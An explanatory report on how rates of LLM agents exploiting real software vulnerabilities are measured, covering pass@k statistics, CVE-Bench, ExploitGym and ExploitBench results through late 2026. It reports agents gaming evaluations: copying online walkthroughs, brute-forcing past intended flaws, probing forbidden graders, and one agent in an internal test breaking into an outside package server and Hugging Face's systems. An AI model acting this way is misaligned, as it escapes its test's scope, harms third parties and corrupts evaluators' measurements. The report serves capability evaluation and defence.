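# How often LLM agents exploit real software vulnerabilities, from GPT-4 to the models of late 2026

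## How an exploitation rate is measured

An exploitation rate is the share of a fixed set of software flaws that an AI system turns into working attacks without human help. Researchers have published such rates since 2024 for systems built on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known figures. OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of fifteen flaws when given a description of each, and 7% of the same flaws without the descriptions. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

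### From discovery to installed patch

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read private files or log in as the administrator. An exploit is a program or series of actions that uses a vulnerability to cause a concrete security breach. Writing an exploit can be hard even when the vulnerability is known. Many flaws only crash the program, and turning a crash into control of the machine takes skill and is impossible for some flaws.

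The public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each listed flaw a number and a short description. The entry CVE-2024-4223, for instance, describes a plug-in for the website software WordPress in which several functions lack a permission check, allowing outsiders to add, change or delete data. It contains no instructions for an attack. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a bug with no effect on security should not count as a vulnerability.

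Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in some forum software on 1 March and tells its maintainers on 3 March. Until 3 March, the flaw is a zero-day vulnerability because the maintainers do not know about it. The researcher keeps the flaw secret while the maintainers write a patch. On 10 April they release the patch and the CVE entry appears. A hospital that runs the software installs the patch on 20 May. During those forty days, called the patch gap, the hospital has a one-day (or N-day) vulnerability, because the flaw is public and has a patch but the hospital's server is still vulnerable.

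Real patch gaps vary a lot. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, studied 18 fixes to the Firefox browser. The median fix was in Mozilla's public source code for 19 days before it reached users in a release. Windows Autopatch, a managed update service, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Firefox and Autopatch are among the faster examples. The gap matters because a patch also guides attackers, who can compare the software before and after the fix to see exactly what changed.

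Zero-days are scarcer. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 that attackers used in 2025 and 78 in 2024. They are also hard to build a test from, because nobody can list unknown flaws. Many testers therefore take catalogued flaws, tell the AI system nothing about them, and call this the zero-day setting, even though the flaws may have been public for years.

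### What an LLM agent is

An LLM agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model receives a task and writes a command. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, runs the command in a terminal or browser and adds the output to the model's input. The model then writes its next command, and the loop continues until the model signals that it is finished or the budget runs out.

The scaffold can be very simple. Fang and colleagues wrote theirs in 91 lines of code and gave GPT-4 a browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter. When given descriptions of the flaws, the agent took about 24 actions per run on average. Scaffolds differ in quality, so an exploitation rate measures the model and scaffold together. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds on the same flaws. One did far worse than the other two, apparently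 because it was designed for exercises with a clear target and explored too little.

### Five choices behind one percentage

An exploitation rate is the share of tested flaws that an agent exploits, and the tested flaws are never a random sample of all flaws. Testers need software they can install and break, which rules out most closed-source products, and they drop flaws they cannot reproduce. Zhu and colleagues started with the CVE entries from six weeks in 2024, kept critical flaws in free, open-source web applications, and ended with 40. They wrote a working exploit for each flaw, which took 5 to 24 hours of labour per flaw, so every task in the set has a solution.

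Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) made the opposite trade-off in *ExploitGym*. Its 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and the Linux kernel, but not every task has a reference exploit, and the researchers acknowledge that some flaws may be unexploitable. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), they estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws permit code execution, meaning that an attacker can run their own instructions on the target. The best result in the main test was 157 successes, which is 17% of all 898 tasks, or 27% of the roughly 584 exploitable by code execution at the midpoint of that estimate.

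An exploitation rate also depends on what the agent is given at the start. Testers may give it only the target's address, or they may supply the CVE description, the patch, the source code, or an input that already crashes the program, each of which removes part of the work. Epoch AI separates discovery (finding a weakness) from exploit development (making use of a known one), and an agent that starts with a crashing input has skipped discovery. Wang and colleagues supply the source code, a description and a crashing input, and by default withhold the patch. Xiao and colleagues, in their Firefox test, supplied the patch but withheld the advisory and the original crashing input. Their agent had to produce a crash before it could exploit it, so comparing the raw percentages from the two tests would show little about which agent was better.

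The definition of success affects the measured rate at least as much. The least strict criterion is a proof-of-concept crash, which requires an input that triggers the flaw without giving the attacker control. Partial control comes next, such as the ability to read or write any part of a program's memory. Code execution is usually the strictest. On the 18 Firefox flaws, Xiao and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, produced crashes for 14 and code execution for 8. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's public model, produced crashes for 11 and code execution for 2. The models were fairly close on crashes, but Mythos Preview achieved code execution on four times as many flaws. Web tests often use a looser standard. In CVE-Bench, the agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight goals, which range from making the site unresponsive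 to logging in as its administrator.

Researchers can limit an agent's attempts, hours or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Wang and colleagues allowed one two-hour attempt per task. When they extended the limit to six hours for two models, the older Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within the first thirty minutes, while Mythos Preview kept adding successes well after the second hour. A short limit can therefore understate the difference between a weak agent and a strong one.

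Finally, the measured rate depends on whether the developer's safeguards are on. Most researchers want to know what a model can do, so they get permission to run it without the filters that block suspect requests. Without these filters, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks. With the default filters on and the standard prompt, it solved none, and in 88% of runs the filters stopped it before it had used a single tool. The unfiltered result measures the model's ability, while the filtered one shows what an ordinary customer gets by asking plainly. Neither measures how often a determined attacker who tries to get round the filters would succeed. Models can still refuse tasks when the filters are off, because developers also train them to decline. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks in the unfiltered test, and each refusal counts as a failure.

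### Repeated attempts

Agents do not behave identically every time, so many testers run each task several times and report pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. Let p be the chance that a single attempt at some flaw succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an agent succeeds on 40% of single attempts (p = 0.40) and gets five attempts (k = 5), the chance that all five fail is 0.6^5, or about 0.08, so pass@5 is 92%. The success rate more than doubles with no change in the agent's skill. GPT-4's results in the test by Fang and colleagues were close to this. It succeeded on 40% of single attempts, and the well-known 87% is its pass@5, meaning that it exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts. The formula gives 13.8.

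The near match is partly luck, because p in the formula is the success rate on one flaw, whereas the 40% is an average over fifteen. An agent that always exploits six of the flaws and never the other nine also averages 40%, but its pass@5 and pass@1000 are both still 40%. The correct procedure, set out in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), is to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that putting the average rate into the formula instead either overstates the result for repeated attempts or leaves it unchanged. However many attempts the agent gets, its true pass rate cannot exceed the share of tasks on which it has any chance of success.

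GPT-4's two failures show how this might happen. One target was a web application whose menus the agent could not operate, and the other had a detailed description in Chinese, which may have confused an agent with English instructions. If the agent's chance on both was zero, retries could never have raised the rate above 87%, though the formula with p = 0.40 gives over 99% by the tenth attempt. Five failed attempts are too few to tell whether the chance is zero or just small. The difference matters to anyone who can pay for many more retries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slow, continuing gains that some benchmarks show over very many attempts to tasks with single-attempt success rates close to zero.

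There is a smaller error in the other direction. For one task, p is itself an estimate from a limited number of runs, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting this estimate straight into the formula understates pass@k on average. The remedy is to make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include at least one success:

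pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Pass@k suits an attacker who works on a private copy of the software and loses nothing by failing. The single-attempt rate is a better measure for attacks on a live server, where failed attempts may raise an alarm. Someone who needs a dependable agent would want a stricter measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this measure as the counterpart of pass@k. For p = 0.40 and k = 5, the chance that all attempts succeed is 1%.

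### Leaked answers and unintended routes

A model may do well on a flaw because its training text contained an analysis of it or even a finished exploit. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing flaws published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Eleven of the fifteen flaws in the GPT-4 test were published after the cutoff, and the agent exploited nine of them, or 82%, so memory is a poor explanation for the headline result. But the agent could also search the web, and choosing recent flaws doesn't prevent it from finding answers there.

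CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls the use of answers found during a test "solution contamination". It found cases in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are hacking exercises in which the agent must retrieve a hidden string. Agents running OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 found walkthroughs online and submitted the strings from them. Such solutions were rare in CAISI's logs, where Hamin and Edelman counted them in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs (*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*). Testers can prevent them by cutting off the agent's internet access, as Xiao and colleagues did. Whether they should depends on what the test is meant to measure. A real attacker facing an unpatched server can download someone else's exploit, so a test that allows this measures the danger to the server fairly well, but it doesn't measure whether the model can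 write an exploit.

The agent may also reach the goal by a different route from the one under test. In CVE-Bench, an agent attacked a payroll system through its login form when the catalogued flaw was on another page and harder to exploit. In CAISI's own version of that benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to use a specific flaw to make a server hang, but instead sent it endless random data until it stopped responding. Under the CVE Program's rules, such brute-force flooding does not normally count as exploiting a vulnerability. Bypasses like this accounted for at least 4.8% of runs. Loose grading can inflate a score much further. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) reports that a stricter check on nine of the benchmark's tasks cut agents' success rates by up to 32.5%.

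One remedy is to run the exploit against the patched software as well. If it still works, it was using some other flaw. Another is to inspect what the agent did. Wang and colleagues use a second AI agent for this, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has people read the transcripts before it publishes a rate. This review is justified because every model examined in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* had attempted forbidden shortcuts in some of its cyber tests.

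An agent that cannot exploit the intended flaw but finds another and breaks in through it has still compromised the machine. The run should therefore count in any judgement of how dangerous the agent is, though not towards the exploitability of the intended flaw.

### The kinds of evidence

Tests on published web-application flaws are the most similar to the original GPT-4 experiment, and they are the best way to measure how much a description of the flaw helps an agent. Browsers, operating systems and large open-source projects are harder targets with stronger defences, and tests on them can show whether an agent can turn a crash into code execution. CTF exercises usually run on systems built for the purpose, so their results are less informative about real software, but they have been used long enough to compare many generations of models. Some researchers convert these results into a time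 horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best scores on the older sets of exercises are now so close to the maximum that these sets no longer distinguish between models.

A cyber range is a simulated network used to test whether an agent can chain separate exploits into a complete attack. Records of real attacks are the only direct evidence of what people do with these agents outside the laboratory. These records provide counts and individual cases but not an exploitation rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed.

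## Tests on published web-application vulnerabilities

### The GPT-4 experiment of April 2024

Web applications suit this kind of test because researchers can install them in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where an agent can attack without harming anyone. Fang and colleagues tested fifteen published flaws this way, most of them in web software such as WordPress. The others included a flaw in a Python library and one in a tool for running programs in isolated containers. Two common types of flaw were cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant code that runs in other visitors' browsers, and SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands to the site's database.

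GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws when it had the descriptions. The other nine models tested, GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models, exploited none. ZAP and Metasploit, two open-source tools that security testers use to find and attack known weaknesses, also exploited none. GPT-4 had to spend some of its effort navigating the websites, which took 70 of the 100 actions in one successful attack on WordPress.

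Fifteen flaws is a small sample. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty: it gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If the agent exploits a share p of n flaws, the ends of the interval are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 62% to 96% for 13 of 15, and 1% to 30% for 1 of 15, the result without descriptions. A score of 0 of 15 is compatible with a success rate of up to 20%, so the test doesn't show that the other nine models were unable to exploit any real flaw.

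The effect of the descriptions is much more certain than either success rate, because both runs used the same vulnerabilities. The agent exploited at least twelve of them only when it had the description, and at most one only when it didn't. If descriptions made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 500 tries.

The intervals also assume that the flaws were drawn independently and at random, which they weren't. Fang and colleagues chose flaws in open-source software that they could reproduce, and favoured ones that other academic papers had cited. Two of the WordPress tasks share one catalogue entry, CVE-2023-1119. GPT-4 exploited both, so counting them as one changes the result only from 13 of 15 to 12 of 14. The choice of flaws matters more, since well-known and easily reproduced flaws are probably easier to exploit than most.

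Without descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the fifteen cases but exploited only one of those five. With descriptions, it exploited thirteen of the fifteen. The descriptions must have helped with more than locating the flaw, so the difference can't be explained entirely by Fang and colleagues' conclusion that uncovering a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

The test's often-quoted cost of $8.80 per successful run is the average cost of a run, $3.52, divided by the 40% success rate. In this figure, repeated exploits of the same flaw count as separate successes. All 75 runs together cost $264 and exploited 13 different flaws, or about $20 per flaw. An attacker who stopped after the first success on each flaw would pay between $8.80 and $20 per flaw.

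### Did GPT-4 write the exploits?

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) replied within weeks in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds details to CVE entries, linked to these exploits, and its page was the first Google result for many of the flaws. Because GPT-4's agent could search the web, Rohlf concluded that it had probably fetched and run other people's exploits. When he gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain.

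This suggests another explanation for the fall from 87% to 7%. A CVE description identifies the flaw, but it also gives the agent something to search for. An agent given only a website's address has no obvious query that leads to the right exploit. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the agent had web search in both runs. Separating them would have required a third run, with descriptions but no internet access. Later tests on browsers and operating systems did cut off internet access.

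Rohlf's argument rebuts the original paper's strongest claim, that the results may show an "emergent capability" (an ability that appears fairly suddenly as models improve). If the agent could download most of the exploits, its success is poor evidence that GPT-4 could write them.

Public exploits do not fully explain GPT-4's success, however. It exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so at least two successes came on flaws for which he found none. Nine other models in the same test exploited nothing, so a public exploit on the web was clearly not enough. The agent also had to find the right page, adapt the instructions to the target system and recover from errors. Rohlf accepts this and calls the agent an "intelligent scanner and crawler". Such an agent is still a danger to an unpatched server.

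Logs of the agent's searches would show how many exploits it copied, but Fang and colleagues published neither the logs nor the agent's code. At OpenAI's request, they also withheld the prompts, offering them only to people who asked. Rohlf objected that attackers probably had similar tools already, so secrecy mainly hurt defenders. He seems right that the secrecy made it impossible for outsiders to settle the central dispute. His own claim that LLMs help defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers is also unsupported by any measurement.

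Two months earlier, Rohlf had made a related complaint about the group's previous paper, in which GPT-4 exploited 11 of 15 flaws in sandboxed websites without being told which flaw to look for. The researchers then tried it on about 50 live websites that looked old and poorly maintained, and it found one flaw, which exposed no personal data. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, Rohlf (2024) pointed out that nobody had compared the agent with existing tools such as sqlmap, a free program that automates SQL injection. The comparison with ZAP and Metasploit in the April paper partly addresses this complaint. Sqlmap turned out to matter a lot in the group's later work.

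### Teams of agents

Fang and colleagues noticed that, in the runs without descriptions, the agent would list several kinds of attack, pick one and stay with it. It might try many forms of SQL injection and never test for cross-site scripting. To address this, they suggested letting the agent start subagents.

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (first released in 2024 and published by the computational linguistics conference EACL in 2026) describes HPTSA, a system in which supervisor agents plan the attack and direct specialist agents, each an expert in one kind of flaw. If the SQL injection specialist fails, for example, a supervisor can send in a different specialist. According to the abstract, which is reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, such teams can exploit real flaws that the agents know nothing about in advance. This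 is a weaker meaning of "zero-day" than the usual one.

Dividing the work among agents fixes the problem of fixation on one kind of attack, but it doesn't obviously help turn a correctly identified flaw into an exploit, which the single agent had also failed to do. In CVE-Bench, the group next tested the same kind of team on a larger set of flaws, and the team did much worse than the 2024 results might have suggested.

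### CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, built CVE-Bench partly because they considered their own earlier tests too limited. Those tests covered few vulnerabilities and checked for only one kind of attack on each. The 40 vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench all come from the same six weeks, so the researchers could not just choose well-known examples. All 40 have a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. The affected applications include website builders, online shops, a mail server and seven AI tools.

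Each application runs in its own set of containers, along with a grader that checks whether the agent achieved one of the eight permitted goals. The agent gets at most 30 rounds of action. The rules forbid attacking the grader or brute-forcing passwords, and the administrator passwords are random strings. The researchers ran GPT-4o five times on each task, with and without the NVD's description of the flaw.

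The paper gives two conflicting sets of results. Its abstract and introduction give a best score of 13%, which the introduction attributes to a team of agents with descriptions and five attempts. The results section gives 13% without descriptions and 25% with them. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents that modify their own scaffolds, lists the original five-attempt scores as 10% without descriptions and 12.5% with them, and the single-attempt scores as 8% and 7%. A score of 12.5% is five of 40 and rounds to the 13% in the abstract, so the lower set is probably correct.

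On those figures, a newer model did far worse than GPT-4 had a year earlier. The Wilson interval for 5 of 40 is 5% to 26%, well below GPT-4's 62% to 96%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The newer test used different vulnerabilities, selected without a preference for much-cited ones, and these may have been harder or had fewer public exploits. The limit of 30 rounds may also have lowered the success rate, since one of GPT-4's successes had taken 100 actions. GPT-4's 87% was therefore not a general exploitation rate for web software.

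Describing the vulnerability to the agents also made surprisingly little difference. Zhu and colleagues note that the descriptions are often brief, so agents still had to explore. Without a description, an agent could look for an easier flaw than the one in the catalogue, and AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, did so. Agents that had a description sometimes succeeded by following it closely. On Spin, a tool for web developers, AutoGPT first tried the wrong port, then corrected itself and carried out the attack outlined in the description. Other agents wasted their rounds scanning unrelated ports or studying the grading server, which they weren't allowed to attack.

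Sqlmap explains many of the successes. The researchers gave it to the SQL injection specialist in the team of agents, and attacks that read the database made up 68% of the team's successes without descriptions of the vulnerabilities and 30% with them. AutoGPT had no successes of this kind. In one run, sqlmap found a weakness in a billing system, but the supervisor then told the specialist to continue by hand. This slowed the attack, because the specialist failed twelve times before it went back to sqlmap and extracted the data. The team's reliance on sqlmap fits Rohlf's view of LLMs as a way to join up existing tools.

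Runs with descriptions cost $0.70 to $1.70 on average, depending on the scaffold, which is less than a run cost in the GPT-4 test. At the best single-attempt success rate of 7%, that works out to $10 to $24 per success, compared with $8.80 in the GPT-4 test.

### Faults in the grading

Later checks found that CVE-Bench had sometimes counted failures as successes. *CyberEvolver* describes three faults. One was in the grader for a form of SQL injection, which checked the database's log for a particular command, although a command can appear there without having been run. Another was in a task where the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server but could pass by contacting the server directly.

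An audit in July 2025 found the first two faults, and *CyberEvolver* gives approximate figures for their effect. With descriptions, the best single-attempt rate was about 29% under the faulty SQL check and 7% after the repair. The forbidden-server fault raised the best single-attempt rate only from about 7% to 8%, but it raised the best score over five attempts from about 12.5% to 22.5%. Version 2.0 of the benchmark fixed both faults. Version 2.1 stopped counting the upload of an arbitrary file as a success and required the agent to run its own code on the server.

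*CyberEvolver* reports the third fault itself. The grader recorded the initial state of a WordPress site and treated later changes as the agent's work. It sometimes recorded that state before WordPress had finished setting up its database, so an agent could get credit for WordPress's own changes.

### From GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI adopted CVE-Bench for its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. According to the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI uses version 1.0 and runs 34 of the 40 tasks because it had technical trouble with the rest. The model gets no description of the flaw and no source code, so it has to probe the application from outside. OpenAI reports the single-attempt success rate over three attempts to measure consistency.

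According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of OpenAI's model for programming, scored 87%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored slightly lower. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90% in February 2026, according to *CyberEvolver*. OpenAI described the results for GPT-5.5, and for GPT-5.6 in July, as slightly better than those of earlier models. In September, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it had retired the test as saturated, meaning that the best scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models.

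| Model | Single-attempt result without a description | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best scaffold (March 2025) | 8% of 40 tasks | *CyberEvolver* |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | close behind GPT-5.2-Codex | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 90% of 34 tasks | *CyberEvolver* |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | slightly above earlier models | OpenAI |
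| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | slightly above earlier models | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | test retired | OpenAI |

The small increases at the top of this series mean little. Three percentage points on 34 tasks is about one task, and the Wilson interval for a 90% score on 34 tasks is roughly 76% to 96%. But differences in scaffolds and the six missing tasks can't plausibly account for most of the rise from 8% to about 90% within a year.

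Lenient grading could account for some of the reported successes. OpenAI was still using version 1.0 in July 2026, a year after the audit. GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% corresponds to about 31 of 34 tasks. The SQL fault affected nine tasks. If the model succeeded on all nine only because of that fault, it would still have solved about 22 tasks, or 65%. The other two faults could lower that figure further, but the published scores don't show by how much. A version 2.1 score for one of these models would be useful.

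A second worry is that models may remember the flaws, which date from the spring of 2024. The training data of models released in late 2025 and 2026 may well contain analyses of them. A model given no description of the flaw would first have to recognise the application and its version, but it can often do so from the website's pages. OpenAI suspects a similar effect in a different benchmark, on browser flaws, where GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another from 2024 and used that to break in.

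Other researchers got much lower scores at about the same time. *CyberEvolver* lists PenForge, which assembles specialist agents for each target, at 20.5% of single attempts in January 2026. It lists AXE, a system for confirming vulnerability reports, at 25% in February, the same month GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. Both systems reached 30% when allowed five attempts. The three results come from different agents and settings, and *CyberEvolver* warns against reading its list as a controlled ranking.

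Even after a generous allowance for the effects of grading and memorization, OpenAI's scores overturn one of the main findings of 2024, that GPT-4 needed a description of the vulnerability to do well, which Fang and colleagues had called fortunate. Less than two years later, by version 1.0's grading, OpenAI's models broke into most of a set of critically flawed web applications at the first attempt, with neither a description nor the source code. The targets were not especially hard, though. OpenAI's security experts consider these vulnerabilities "relatively straightforward", any of eight kinds of damage counts as success, and nobody defends the application while the agent works.

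## Tests on browsers, operating systems and large open-source projects

### From a crash to control

An agent can exploit many web flaws with a single request. Browsers, operating systems and widely shared code libraries are harder targets. Most of them are written in C and C++, where a small mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Triggering such a mistake usually crashes the program. To take control of it, an attacker has to choose exactly what gets overwritten and with what. Most attackers first gain intermediate abilities called primitives, such as reading any part of the program's memory.

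Built-in defences make each step harder. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts code and data at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker doesn't know where to find them. Stack canaries are secret values in memory that expose certain overwrites before they do harm. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, also keeps a web page's objects in a walled-off region called a sandbox, so an attacker who corrupts one of them still can't reach the rest of the program's memory.

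### ExploitGym

ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, tests whether agents can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Of its 898 tasks, 520 come from 161 open-source projects such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to obtain a secret string, which it can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. The researchers ran the main test with the standard defences off, then switched them on and reran the tasks that each agent had solved.

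| Model (May 2026) | Intended flaw, defences off | Any flaw, defences off | Intended flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, which is 17.5% of the total and about 27% of those thought to permit code execution. Some of the remaining tasks are also exploitable, since agents exploited 239 different flaws across all models and some longer, six-hour runs.

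Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the flaws in ordinary programs and the same share in V8, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better on V8 than on ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder, but this is true only of the raw counts. The kernel was harder. Mythos Preview exploited 6% of the kernel flaws and GPT-5.5 11%, while no other model exploited more than one. Kernel flaws often depend on split-second timing, many processes share the same memory, and a crash leaves the agent little to learn from.

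A low score can also mean that the agent gave up. Claude Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved fewer than half as many tasks. It often decided that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped after an average of 14 minutes.

The second column of results also counts break-ins through a flaw other than the intended one. An AI judge separated these from the intended exploits by reading each agent's record and files. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 58 successful runs by hand. The labels from a judge built on GPT-5.5 matched theirs on all 58 runs, and those from one built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched on 56. In both of its errors, the Opus 4.6 judge accepted an exploit of the wrong flaw. It was the only judge for the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs, so a few of Mythos Preview's 157 successes may also have used the wrong flaw. If exploits of any flaw count, the two leading models are close,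 at 25% and 23%.

Agents usually found the other flaw near the one they were studying. An exception came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym internally on models without their usual safeguards. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), an agent trying to solve the benchmark exploited a zero-day in a server that supplied software packages, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

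With the defences on, Mythos Preview kept 45 of its 157 successes, or 5% of all tasks. GPT-5.5 kept 21, and the four weakest models kept none. These figures may be slightly low, because nobody reran the tasks that an agent had failed the first time. In one case, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line input that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and worked up to running its own code on the normal version, but it failed with the defences back on. Mythos Preview's 17.5% success rate without the defences therefore reflects an easier problem than an attacker faces on an up-to-date computer.

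The comparison between developers is also flawed. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, states that all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file. Anthropic also ran the Mythos Preview trials itself. The extra file might explain some of the lead over GPT-5.5, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between Mythos Preview's 157 and Opus 4.6's 15.

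GPT-5.5's attempts cost $34.55 on average, and 120 of its 898 attempts succeeded. Including failed attempts, each successful exploit cost about $260. The equivalent figure for Opus 4.6 was about $1,300, even though its attempts were cheaper.

### ExploitBench

ExploitGym's main score records only success or failure. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 steps to find out where models stop. The steps start with reaching the faulty code and causing a crash, continue with building exploit primitives inside and then outside the V8 sandbox, and end with running code of the agent's choice. The test uses 41 V8 flaws and leaves every standard defence on. Agents receive each flaw's description and patch, but no crashing input.

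In May 2026, the eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes, and some built primitives inside the sandbox. Only GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox, on one flaw, and it achieved code execution on that flaw only when it ran in OpenAI's own scaffold. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws (44%, 95% Wilson interval 30% to 59%). Cheng and colleagues count 21 when they include a second set of runs, in which automatic prompts urged the agent to use its whole budget.

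The public models got furthest with flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages, and built no primitives from flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Mythos Preview exploited both kinds.

Its 44% is far above its result on V8 flaws in ExploitGym, where it exploited 17 of 185 (9%) with the defences on. Both tests used the same model and software, but Lee and Brumley supplied the patch, allowed three runs per flaw, and took their flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits. ExploitGym includes many crashes found by automated testing, some of which may not be exploitable.

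Copying from known exploits doesn't fully explain Mythos Preview's results. For one flaw, the public exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Its exploit followed a plan that Lee and the writer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex.

Lee and Brumley limit agents to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one tool call. They argue that a time limit like ExploitGym's penalises slow models, and cite an eightfold spread in the number of turns models took there. Most of that spread arose because Opus 4.7, which took the fewest turns, stopped early. The fastest model made only about 2.6 times as many calls per minute as the slowest. The time limit probably did help GPT-5.5, which ran nearly twice as fast as Mythos Preview.

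Scores on ExploitBench rose quickly. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported in August 2026 that the Chinese company Z.ai gave its new GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to Gooding (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's score includes credit for intermediate steps and combines five attempts per flaw, so a score below 100% isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 of 41. A perfect score should still mean that the model achieved code execution at least once on every flaw, which the best public model four months earlier had done on only one.

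That score partly reflects memory, since this was the test in which Astra recalled an old flaw after failing to exploit the assigned one. OpenAI therefore built a private test from flaws published after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On that test, Astra did clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI also gave Astra a browser's source code, web access and up to 64 subagents. Human experts supervised but offered no research ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several zero-days and combined them into an attack that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that the test version lacked some of the released product's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and gained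 full control of the system in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside laboratory, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34. Astra successfully attacked browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges.

### From patch to exploit

Real attackers are rarely given an input that crashes the program, but they can usually get the patch for open-source software. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn patches into exploits without internet access. For the 18 Firefox flaws, they gave each model three attempts to produce a crash and, if it succeeded, three more to turn the crash into an exploit.

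| Anthropic model (June 2026) | Firefox crashes, of 18 | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes, of 21 | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

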